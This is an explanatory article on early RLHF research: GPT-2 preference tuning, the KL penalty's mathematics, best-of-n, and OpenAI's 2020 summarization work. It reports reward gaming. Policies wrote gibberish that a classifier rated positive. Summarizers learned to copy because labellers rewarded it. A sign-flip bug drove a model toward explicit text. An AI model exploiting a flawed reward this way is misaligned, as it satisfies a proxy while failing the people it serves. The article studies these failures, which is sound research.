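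The team collected labels in two ways. In the offline version, labellers compared only outputs of the untuned model, and the reward model was finished before PPO began. The risk is that the policy drifts towards kinds of text the reward model has never seen. In the online version, labellers kept comparing outputs of the current policy during training. The number of labels required before episode $n$ was

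$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right),$$

where $N_0$ is the number before PPO starts and $N$ is the total. This schedule asks for most labels early, and 75% of the labels beyond $N_0$ are due by the halfway point. The team retrained the reward model 19 times along the way, each time starting again from the original language model.

Ziegler and colleagues started both the policy and the reward model from GPT-2 but kept them as separate networks. They tried several times to use one network with two outputs, which would have saved computation and might have helped the reward model keep up as the policy found new ways to score well. These attempts failed because the two tasks had such different amounts of data. The policy trained on 2 million episodes and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels, a ratio of 33 to 1. To stop the policy's updates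 from erasing what the shared network had learned about people's preferences, they would have had to repeat the same labels many times, which led to overfitting.

### 5,000 comparisons for a change of style

Before paying for human labels, the team tested the method on a reward they could compute. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used its log-odds of "positive" as the reward for continuing a passage from a book. A simulated labeller always picked the continuation with the highest score. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated choices, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 did nearly as well as when PPO optimized the classifier's score directly.

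Without the KL penalty, the policy in the same set-up produced nonsense that the classifier rated highly. It continued the passage "And she would always love him for that." with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and gave the same response to passages about a dress and an exploding aircraft. The classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. It had been trained on real reviews, in which words like "easily" and "instantly" presumably indicate a satisfied customer, and had not seen nonsense of this kind.

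The researchers also tried replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, a standard extra reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. The output was still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". Unlike the KL penalty, which favours the kind of variety found in GPT-2's own writing, an entropy bonus favours variety of any kind. Labellers in the real experiments judged only the style of a continuation, so only the KL penalty rewarded making sense and staying on topic.

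The method worked well with real labellers and the penalty in place. The team took 1,024 book passages and had three labellers compare each pair of models on each passage. The majority preferred the model tuned on 5,000 offline comparisons to the untuned one on 88% of passages for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Using 20,000 comparisons or collecting the labels online made almost no difference.

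Labellers also preferred the policy trained on their choices to the one trained on the review classifier 77% of the time. The classifier had learned to recognise how satisfied customers write. Given a passage about a tense meeting in a hall with two hearths, the policy trained on the classifier had a character say, "I love this. I love this whole room," while the policy trained on human feedback had the characters smile at each other.

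For that scene and another at a police station, the paper prints six continuations from the fine-tuned model, and somebody smiles in every one. Nobody smiles in the six from the untuned model. GPT-2 could already describe a smiling constable before fine-tuning, and training on the comparisons made it do so almost every time.

Pretraining probably helped the reward model just as much. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the tasks needed so little data because language models learn to distinguish positive from negative while learning to predict text. Earlier work at OpenAI had shown that a few labelled examples are enough to bring out this ability. The reward model then only has to learn which of the qualities it already recognizes are the ones labellers want.

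### Summaries that copy

GPT-2's training data included web posts that end with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a short version of the post. For summarization, the researchers therefore cut each post or article to 500 tokens, added "TL;DR:" and let GPT-2 write up to 75 more tokens. This way, the untuned model could attempt summaries without being given any examples of the task.

The main policy trained on 60,000 online comparisons for each dataset. The table shows how often labellers preferred its summaries to the alternatives, again by majority vote of three people on 1,024 texts.

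| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after SFT on reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-2 after SFT, then 60,000 comparisons | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-2 tuned on 60,000 offline comparisons | 64% | 65% |
| Human reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time, but they usually preferred the first three sentences of the post to the model's summary, so the model had probably not mastered summarization. Some of the references were easy to beat. For example, the reference for a fan's long, heartfelt post about the musician Emma Blackery is "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Poor references like this can't fully explain the result, because the labellers also preferred the first three sentences of news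 articles to the reference summaries 89% of the time.

The tuned policy mostly copied from the source text. The next table shows the share of sentences in each model's summaries that appear word for word in the source, based on OpenAI's figures on novel sentences, and how many summaries out of 30 the researchers judged accurate.

| Source of the summary | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
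|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 1% | 3% | not counted | not counted |
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| SFT | 3% | 16% | 8/30 | 19/30 |
| SFT, then comparisons | 6% | 30% | 11/30 | 20/30 |
| Comparisons only | 71% | 98% | 26/30 | 29/30 |

Copying made the summaries more truthful, because a sentence copied whole from an article usually stays true. The models that wrote in their own words often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into false statements. With only 30 summaries per cell, small differences mean little, but the gap between 6 and 29 is far too large to be chance.

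Ziegler and colleagues think reinforcement learning amplified something GPT-2 already did. The untuned model sometimes copied, the copies were accurate, and labellers had instructions to mark down inaccuracy, so copying was rewarded and became more common. For example, the untuned model begins its summary of the Blackery post with "I'm a musician myself, have been for many years now", a slightly altered sentence from the post. The tuned policy starts with the post's exact sentence and keeps copying.

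The policy was selective about what it copied. Its summaries began with the same three words as the news article 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article began with a label such as "Winner:" or "Fully charged:". On Reddit, the rate fell from 28% to 0.2% for posts that opened with words like "hi" or "okay". The untuned model also skipped these openings, so the researchers could not show that their reward model had learned anything beyond favoring copies.

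The policy that went through SFT first copied much less, although its training also used 60,000 comparisons. Initial copying rates cannot explain the difference, since the untuned and SFT models both started by copying 3% to 4% of their sentences on Reddit posts, yet ended at 71% and 6%. Perhaps SFT had made long copied passages so unlikely that the KL penalty kept the policy away from them, or the labels collected in the two runs may have differed.

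ROUGE and the labellers ranked the models differently. On news articles, the average of the three ROUGE scores was 31.6 for SFT followed by comparisons, 31.1 for SFT alone and 28.7 for comparisons alone. The labellers preferred the comparisons-only policy to both of the others. Earlier work had found ROUGE to be a poor measure of quality, but the researchers also came to distrust their labellers' judgments.

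The case for online labels is weaker than the paper suggests. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online policy to the offline one 71% of the time according to the introduction, but 64% according to the table of results. Much of even the smaller lead may be due to chance. In the same table, a policy trained on 30,000 online labels beat the one trained on 60,000 by 60% to 40% on Reddit posts. With 1,024 posts, sampling error would be only a few percentage points, so the difference must come mainly from variation between training runs. Repeating the runs was impractical for Ziegler and colleagues because they trained with people in the loop. They do report that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate when they read them, which is some further evidence for online labels.

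### How the labelling failed

OpenAI instructed labellers to choose a useful summary that accurately states the important points, and to consider a summary bad if it included information missing from the source. The instructions did not mention copying. Copied sentences are easy to spot, but checking a paraphrase requires reading the source closely. According to OpenAI, labellers wanted to work quickly and could do so with the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". The researchers read the same material and disagreed with the labellers, finding the human references accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

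Measurements of agreement point the same way, though not strongly. Two people who pick at random from four summaries agree 25% of the time. On Reddit posts, two researchers agreed 61% of the time and two labellers 46%, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time. This is what one would expect if the labellers shared a rule that the researchers didn't use. The margins of error are large enough that the gap between 46% and 38% could be chance, and on the happiness task the labellers agreed slightly more with the researchers than with each other. (The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers on the two tasks, but the table assigns these numbers to pairs of labellers.)

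Scale AI checked its workers by mixing in test questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed, and it removed workers who did badly on them. But the test questions used outputs of the untuned model. As the policy changed, its outputs stopped resembling the test questions, so a worker could in principle have told them apart. Online training also needed labels within about half an hour, so the reward model might already have trained on a careless worker's answers by the time Scale AI identified that worker.

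The final evaluation could not reveal the problem because it used labellers from the same pool with the same instructions. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". The 96% win rate over human references shows that the policy learned what the labellers rewarded, but it is poor evidence that the summaries were good.

The researchers blamed the quality of the data more than the algorithm. They planned instead to collect labels in large batches, training the reward model on each batch and then freezing it while PPO trained the policy, before collecting the next batch. This would leave more time to check the labels. They also suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, since two people who disagree about the worst flaw may still agree that both flaws are real. OpenAI's next summarization project, in 2020, rebuilt the labelling process.

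### A flipped sign

One night, a programming error produced a policy that was as bad as possible by the labellers' standards. The team had reorganized some code and accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually produce nonsense, because an objective with its sign reversed also pays the policy to move away from the reference model. But the same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty too. The two errors cancelled out for the penalty and left only the preferences reversed:

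$$R_{\text{bug}}(x,y) = -r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Training now rewarded the policy for text that labellers would hate but GPT-2 might plausibly write. The instructions for the happiness task told labellers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. Soon the policy wrote nothing else, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

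Random noise might also have scored badly with the labellers, but the penalty for it would have been far too large. Suppose the policy always wrote the same 24 unrelated tokens, and the reference model gave each of them a chance of 1 in 50,257. The log ratio would be 24 × log 50,257, or about 260 nats, compared with a target of 10 for the happiness task. The penalty for explicit prose was much smaller. GPT-2 had learned from web pages and books and could already write such prose fluently, so the reversed reward only had to make it more likely.

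A policy with random weights could not have failed in this way, because it would have written noise whichever sign the reward had, and anyone looking at a sample would have seen that something was broken. The pretrained policy could pursue the wrong objective as competently as the right one. The labellers saw the explicit text while training was still running but had no way to stop it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving labellers something like the cord on Toyota's production lines that any worker can pull to stop the line.

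### A pretrained judge for small summarizers

At about the same time, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*) also learned a reward for summarization from human judgements, but they used pretraining only in the reward model. Their data were existing ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, with five people rating each summary. They used BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained to understand text rather than write it, to turn the articles and summaries into lists of numbers. They then trained a small network on these lists, using the pairwise loss from RLHF, to predict which of two summaries people had rated higher. They kept BERT frozen because 2,500 summaries were too few to retrain it.

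They also compared BERT with two encoders that had pretrained representations only of single words, using the same labels and loss. The rank correlation between predicted scores and human ratings was 0.505 with BERT, and 0.354 and 0.318 with the other encoders. For ROUGE-1, which needs a reference summary, it was 0.290. This is fairly direct evidence that a pretrained reward model learns more from a small number of labels. However, the way BERT was used also mattered. In a different design that scored summaries by comparing sentences for similarity and repetition, BERT reached 0.325 and did worse than both simpler encoders.

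The policies in this work were small networks that select sentences from an article. In one system, a separate network then rewrote the selected sentences, but reinforcement learning did not change that network. Because the policies could only select sentences, they could not drift into gibberish and needed no KL penalty, but they also could not learn to write better sentences.

Five people rated the extracted summaries of 30 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The policy trained on the learned reward averaged 2.52, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two earlier systems trained on ROUGE. In the system that rewrites sentences, replacing ROUGE with the learned reward raised the average rating from 1.75 to 2.20 on 20 articles, while ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2. The learned reward led to higher ratings in both tests, but the tests were small.

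As with GPT-2, copied sentences did better than rewritten ones. Böhm and colleagues attribute the lower ratings of the rewritten summaries partly to factual errors. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promises to be on time after Floyd Mayweather arrives late, but the rewritten summary has Mayweather making the promise. The sentence-selecting policy received a hand-written bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences it chose. Those three sentences had also beaten GPT-2 at OpenAI, so part of the policy's success may come from the usual structure of a news story.

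Böhm and colleagues studied the reward on news articles in more detail, including how well it matched people's ratings. The GPT-2 experiments covered more tasks and used a large pretrained model for both the policy and the reward model. The policy could therefore write anything the pretrained model could, good or bad, so the quality of the reward mattered much more.

### Whether the work sped up AI

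Some people who worry about AI risk later argued that RLHF research did more harm than good. Their main objection was that it made language models more useful and profitable, which attracted money and competitors and sped up the development of dangerous capabilities. One critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and estimated that ChatGPT alone had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI.

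In 2023, Christiano defended the work. He argued that researchers need to get models to do what people want before they can make progress on harder problems, and that many safety proposals use the same ingredients as RLHF. He also argued that companies would have developed the method anyway once it mattered commercially. In his view, if safety researchers had avoided it, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress might have come later but more suddenly. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

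He estimated the effect of ChatGPT's release at one to four weeks, while the critic thought it was closer to eight to sixteen. Both offered these as rough guesses, and nobody has a good way to measure such effects.

Christiano conceded that researchers could have waited and worked on something else, because most of the methods meant to build on RLHF did not work well even with GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

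Much of the remaining disagreement was about what RLHF added to a good base model. Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good conversations. He gave more credit to the better underlying model and to the free, convenient chat interface. The critic doubted that supervised learning would have worked as well, because it is hard to write enough examples to teach a chatbot everything it should avoid. The critic took the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but this relied on guesses about how Microsoft had trained it. Others thought that poor supervised training could explain the behaviour just as well.

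## How the KL penalty ties the tuned model to its starting point

Part of the disagreement over what RLHF adds to a base model can be worked out mathematically. For any reward and any strength of KL penalty, a short formula gives the best possible policy, which is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. Ziegler and colleagues stated the formula in 2019 without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved it in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, using only algebra and logarithms. PPO does not fully reach this policy, so the formula describes the target of training rather than the finished model.

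### Deriving the best possible policy

Take a single prompt, and write $\rho(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ for the probability of answer $y$ under the reference model and the policy. The objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right].$$

The first step is to move the reward inside the logarithm. Since $\log e^a = a$, the reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$. A difference of two logarithms is the logarithm of a quotient, so

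$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is a positive number for each answer, but these numbers do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The denominator in $J$ is therefore $Z\pi^*(y)$. Because the policy's probabilities add up to 1, $\log Z$ comes out of the sum as a constant:

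$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*).$$

The policy affects only the last term, which is smallest when the KL divergence is zero. It cannot be negative, because $\log t \le t-1$ for every positive $t$, and so

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} \le \sum_y \big(\pi^*(y)-\pi(y)\big) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

The two sides are equal only if $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$.

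### An example with three answers

Suppose a base model can give only three responses to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It produces another request of the same kind (A) with probability 0.90, an explanation for adults (B) with probability 0.099, and an explanation a child could follow (C) with probability 0.001. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, respectively.

At $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^3 \approx 20.1$. The products are 0.900, 0.269 and 0.020, which add to 1.189. Dividing each product by this total gives the new probabilities. The table also shows the results for smaller values of $\beta$.

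| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.757 | 0.226 | 0.017 | 0.28 | 0.10 nats |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.442 | 0.359 | 0.198 | 0.95 | 1.20 nats |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.0003 | 0.004 | 0.995 | 2.99 | 6.85 nats |

Even at $\beta = 1$, C is 17 times as likely as before, but it started so low that the policy still hardly ever writes it. C becomes the usual answer only when the penalty is weak. If C had started at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, its probability at $\beta = 0.2$ would be only 17%, and B's would be 78%. If C had started at exactly zero, it would stay there for every $\beta$, because any multiple of zero is zero.

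A language model gives every token some probability, so no answer has a probability of exactly zero. If the tuned model always gives the same answer $y$, its KL divergence from the starting model is $\log(1/\rho(y))$ nats, which grows by 2.3 nats for each tenfold drop in $\rho(y)$.

### Cheap and expensive changes

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers at a time, which removes $Z$ from the formula:

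$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\rho(y_1)}{\rho(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The first term on the right comes from the starting model and the second comes from the reward. In the example, B is 99 times as likely as C under the starting model, but C's reward is higher by 2, so C becomes more likely than B once $\beta$ falls below $2/\log 99$, or about 0.44. If B and C had the same reward, B would stay 99 times as likely as C at any $\beta$.

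The same reasoning applies to whole categories of answers, so a policy can change its style with only a small KL divergence. If one in 20 of the starting model's continuations contains a smile, the policy can include a smile in every continuation at a divergence of log 20, or about 3 nats, and keep all the variety among the continuations that contain one. The 10-nat target for happy continuations would be enough for the policy to do in every sample something that GPT-2 did in one of 22,000.

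The effect of the starting model is especially clear when a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Dymetman (2026) works out this case in full in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. The ideal policy multiplies the base model's odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 9 when $\beta$ is about 0.455. Then a base model that is right 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9) improves to 50%, and one that is right half the time improves to 90%. Being right every time would require a KL divergence from the base model of 2.3 nats for the weaker model and 0.7 for the stronger one.

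The same $\beta$ therefore constrains a weak model much more than a strong one, which makes experiments with different base models hard to compare. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model of planning, in which the penalty preserves useful diversity if the base model is capable but can hold back learning if it is weak.

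### Tuning as Bayesian inference

In Bayesian statistics, the updated probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability multiplied by how well it explains the evidence, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same structure. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the starting model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence. A small $\beta$ corresponds to strong evidence, which can outweigh a prior probability of one in a thousand.

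Korbak and colleagues argue that the objective suits a language model only because of the penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly and the policy had explored every possible text. They acknowledge that one might want only the single best translation or summary, but say that a full distribution is still useful, for example for measuring how uncertain the model is.

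"RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference" also questions whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. It credits the KL divergence for the success of RLHF, because reward maximization degenerates without a KL term, while other methods that minimize a KL divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. This is partly a dispute about names, since PPO performs the same updates under either description. But the Bayesian description helps diagnose failures, because it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. The GPT-2 summarizer that copied whole sentences had a bad target, because the labels rewarded copying. A policy that has not finished training does not yet match its target, whether that target is good or bad.

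Researchers can also choose the target distribution directly. In their paper on distribution matching, Korbak and colleagues give the example of requiring half of a model's texts to mention women. A reward for individual texts cannot express this, because whether another text should mention women depends on how many of the others do. The KL penalty allows only targets of the form $\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

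The Bayesian account initially left one regularity unexplained. Anthropic researchers had found that during RLHF the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, have since proved that the ideal policy's gain in reward is exactly

$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\rho) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi^*)\big].$$

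If the rewards of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, this becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\rho)}$. Moving 2 nats away then gains 2 standard deviations of reward, and gaining 4 takes 8 nats. Real rewards are not exactly bell-shaped, so the square root is an approximation. The formula also ignores errors in the reward model. In the same paper, the possible damage from these errors grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty gives no protection if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are too common.

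### Best-of-n

Best-of-n reweights the starting model's answers without any training. It samples $n$ answers from the model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If no single answer is very likely, this multiplies the probability of an answer that scores higher than a fraction $u$ of the model's possible answers by about $n u^{n-1}$. With $n = 64$, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 34 times as likely, while a middling one is almost never chosen. No answer can become more than $n$ times as likely.

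The KL divergence from the starting model is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 3.2 nats for $n = 64$. Researchers had used this expression for years as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. However large $n$ gets, the most that can happen is that the good answer becomes certain, which costs log 2, or 0.69 nats. The expression is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice. For $n = 64$ and a model that gives no answer more than a one-in-a-million chance, it is off by less than 0.01 nats.

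The bound on the KL divergence is much larger in the other direction, from the starting model to best-of-n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as $n - 1 - \log n$, or about 59 nats for $n = 64$. It is larger because best-of-64 almost never keeps a poor answer that the starting model would often write.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it does not always achieve the highest average reward for a given KL divergence. In the moon landing example, best-of-64 would choose B 94% of the time and C 6%, for an average reward of 1.12 at a KL divergence of 2.35 nats. The ideal policy at the same divergence averages 1.48, because it also depends on the size of the scores, and C scores three times as high as B. With a real model and its enormous range of answers, the gap can be much smaller. *The Asymptotics of Language Model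 Alignment with Memory* (2026) describes a case with no gap, where the reward rises in proportion to $\log u$.

The drawback of this method is that it needs so much computation whenever someone uses the model. Reaching a KL divergence of 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples for every prompt. Reinforcement learning changes the model once, during training, so it doesn't need these extra samples for each prompt.

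### How close PPO comes

Ziegler and colleagues measured how far PPO fell short of the ideal policy in their test with the Amazon review classifier, where they knew the true reward. They estimated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After the usual 2 million episodes, PPO was still significantly below this limit, but longer training largely closed the gap. The estimate was impractical at larger divergences because the continuations that dominate the ideal policy there are too rare in samples from the reference model.

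The gap was still there in 2026. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the limit in a similar way for a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to it, but PPO stayed well below. So did two newer methods: GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Samples from the starting model can miss rare, excellent answers, so the true limit may be higher than the estimate.

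If PPO stops this far short, the policy may stay close to its starting point partly because training was limited, and not only because of the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which adopts the Bayesian reading, notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy reaches the same KL divergence. The overoptimization experiments of 2020 to 2022 are also relevant.

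A policy may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. Dymetman demonstrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, but the policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it chooses the last token without access to the first. The ideal policy would spread its probability over all nine correct sequences. At $\beta = 0.2$, the trained policy put 97% on 000, 111 and 222, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on 000 alone. Other policies with the same limitation came much closer to the ideal distribution, but they produced correct sequences less often, and a small $\beta$ makes correctness matter most. A large language model can use far more of the preceding text than this toy model, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

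GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a tuned model can lose variety even when training works as intended. With $\beta = 0.001$, which they call a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely answers about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other in the ideal policy. On the Reddit task in the 2019 experiments, a reward advantage of one standard deviation would multiply an answer's relative probability by $e^{33}$, or more than $10^{14}$. When two answers have equal rewards, the ideal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities in the starting model, however lopsided. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good but rare answers by just enough to cancel the difference. For two equally good answers that start at 99 to 1, the rarer one would get an extra $\beta \log 99$.

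The way the penalty is implemented can change the objective. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the log ratio from the reward, which on average produces the correct gradient. If the same log ratio goes directly into the loss, its average gradient is zero, so the penalty adds noise and does not keep the model close to the reference model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested such variants on mathematics problems with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Putting the log ratio in the loss made training unstable at several values of $\beta$. GRPO's usual version, which puts a different estimate of the divergence in the loss, trained stably but does not optimize the intended objective. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward, as in early RLHF, gave better results, including on science questions outside the training task.

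### Moving the reference model

The formula assumes that the reference model never changes. If researchers replace it with the current policy and train again, the reward multiplies the probabilities a second time:

$$\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} \times e^{r(y)/\beta} = \rho(y)\,e^{2r(y)/\beta}.$$

Two perfectly optimized rounds at $\beta = 1$ therefore give the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.5$. In the moon landing example, the KL divergence is 0.10 nats in the first round and 0.42 nats in the second, each measured from that round's reference model, but the final policy is 1.20 nats from the original model.

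*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves the general result that $T$ rounds at $\beta$ equal one round at $\beta/T$. In its experiments on five mathematics benchmarks, the average score was 33.0 with a fixed reference model and 46.6 with regular resets. A program checked the answers. With a learned reward model, resets would also give the policy more room to exploit that model's mistakes.

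The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes the policy answer one question instead of continuing the text can have the same effect on thousands of others, including some that the reference model almost never answered. The objective includes no reward or penalty for prompts outside the training set, so the formula can't predict how the policy will respond to them. Only experiments can measure how far a preference learned on one set of prompts carries over to others.

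## 2020 to 2021: summaries, books and answers from the web

In 2020 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI applied preference tuning to larger base models in three projects: summaries of Reddit posts, summaries of whole books, and answers to questions researched on the web. Each project began with GPT-3 or a similar model and taught it the task by supervised fine-tuning before training on any comparisons. People preferred the finished systems to models that had only imitated examples. Reinforcement learning's contribution is less clear, because imitation was rarely given equal resources, and in the web project best-of-n sampling did better than reinforcement learning.

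### A second attempt at Reddit summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summarization, the task on which the 2019 labellers had rewarded GPT-2 for copying. They filtered about 3 million Reddit posts down to 123,169 with author-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Roughly two thirds of these posts were about relationships.

The team put most of its new effort into the labels. It hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and trained them on examples in which researchers explained their own choices. Before reading the post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to say, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. The labeller then read the post and used a 9-point scale to record which summary was better and how confident they were. Researchers answered questions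 in a shared chat room and dismissed the least accurate workers. As planned after the 2019 experiments, the team collected labels in large batches instead of online, for a total of 64,832 comparisons, and after each batch it retrained its models on all the comparisons so far.

On pairs of summaries from the same small SFT model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Across the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. Using the majority of three labels would have raised agreement, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more summaries.

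Stiennon and colleagues also tried removing low-confidence comparisons, but this usually made the reward model less accurate. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, later found something similar in the same data. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. The set with the least agreement between labellers produced the worst model, but a set with a range of agreement levels produced a better model than the set with the most agreement. Pairs that everybody agrees on tend to differ in obvious ways, so they contain little information about the finer points of a good summary.

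### Protecting the pretrained policy

The models had the same design as GPT-3, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters in the main experiments. Each was pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The team fine-tuned them on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and used the resulting SFT model to initialize both the policy and the reward model. A frozen copy of the SFT model was the reference for the KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.05$.

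Ziegler and colleagues had used one network with two outputs, one for the policy and one for PPO's value function, which predicts the reward. This saves memory, but every correction to the reward predictions also changes the weights that generate the text. Early in training, the policy already generates good text, but the reward predictions are poor and need large corrections. Stiennon and colleagues found that these updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy before it had learned anything from the reward.

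They therefore gave the value function its own network and initialized it as a copy of the reward model, which was already trained to score summaries. In a direct comparison, separate networks reached a clearly higher reward than a shared one. The drawback was that training at the larger size involved four networks of 6.7 billion parameters each: the policy, value function, reward model and reference model. Sharing would have done much less harm to a policy with random weights, which has no prior ability for value function training to overwrite.

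### Small tuned models against large supervised ones

The main test was how often labellers preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written. The tuned 1.3B model won 61% of the time, while a supervised 13B model won 43%. The tuned 6.7B model did significantly better than the tuned 1.3B model, so a better base model still helped after preference tuning.

Some of the advantage came from length. The tuned models wrote summaries near the upper limit of 48 tokens, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the preferred summary from which policies had written the pair and the log of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that log to zero gives the predicted result for summaries of equal length. With this correction, the 6.7B model's win rate dropped by about 5 points, to roughly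 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the tuned 6.7B model a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the Reddit authors. The largest improvement was in coverage of important information. Unlike in 2019, tuning did not lead the models to mostly copy the post. The share of a summary's word pairs that matched the post was 46% for the tuned 6.7B model and 49% for the supervised model it started from, though at 1.3B tuning raised the share slightly, from 49% to 53%.

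The comparison with supervised learning lacks an important control. The supervised models imitated summaries that Reddit users wrote quickly and for free, while the tuned models also benefited from thousands of hours of trained labellers' time. A perfect imitation of the Reddit users would win about half of its comparisons against them, so a supervised model of any size had little room to exceed 50%. A fair control would have been to pay the same labellers to write good summaries for the same number of hours, and then fine-tune on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say it was too expensive. Computation was also expensive. The reinforcement learning run for the 6.7B model alone took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to 320 graphics processors running for one day.

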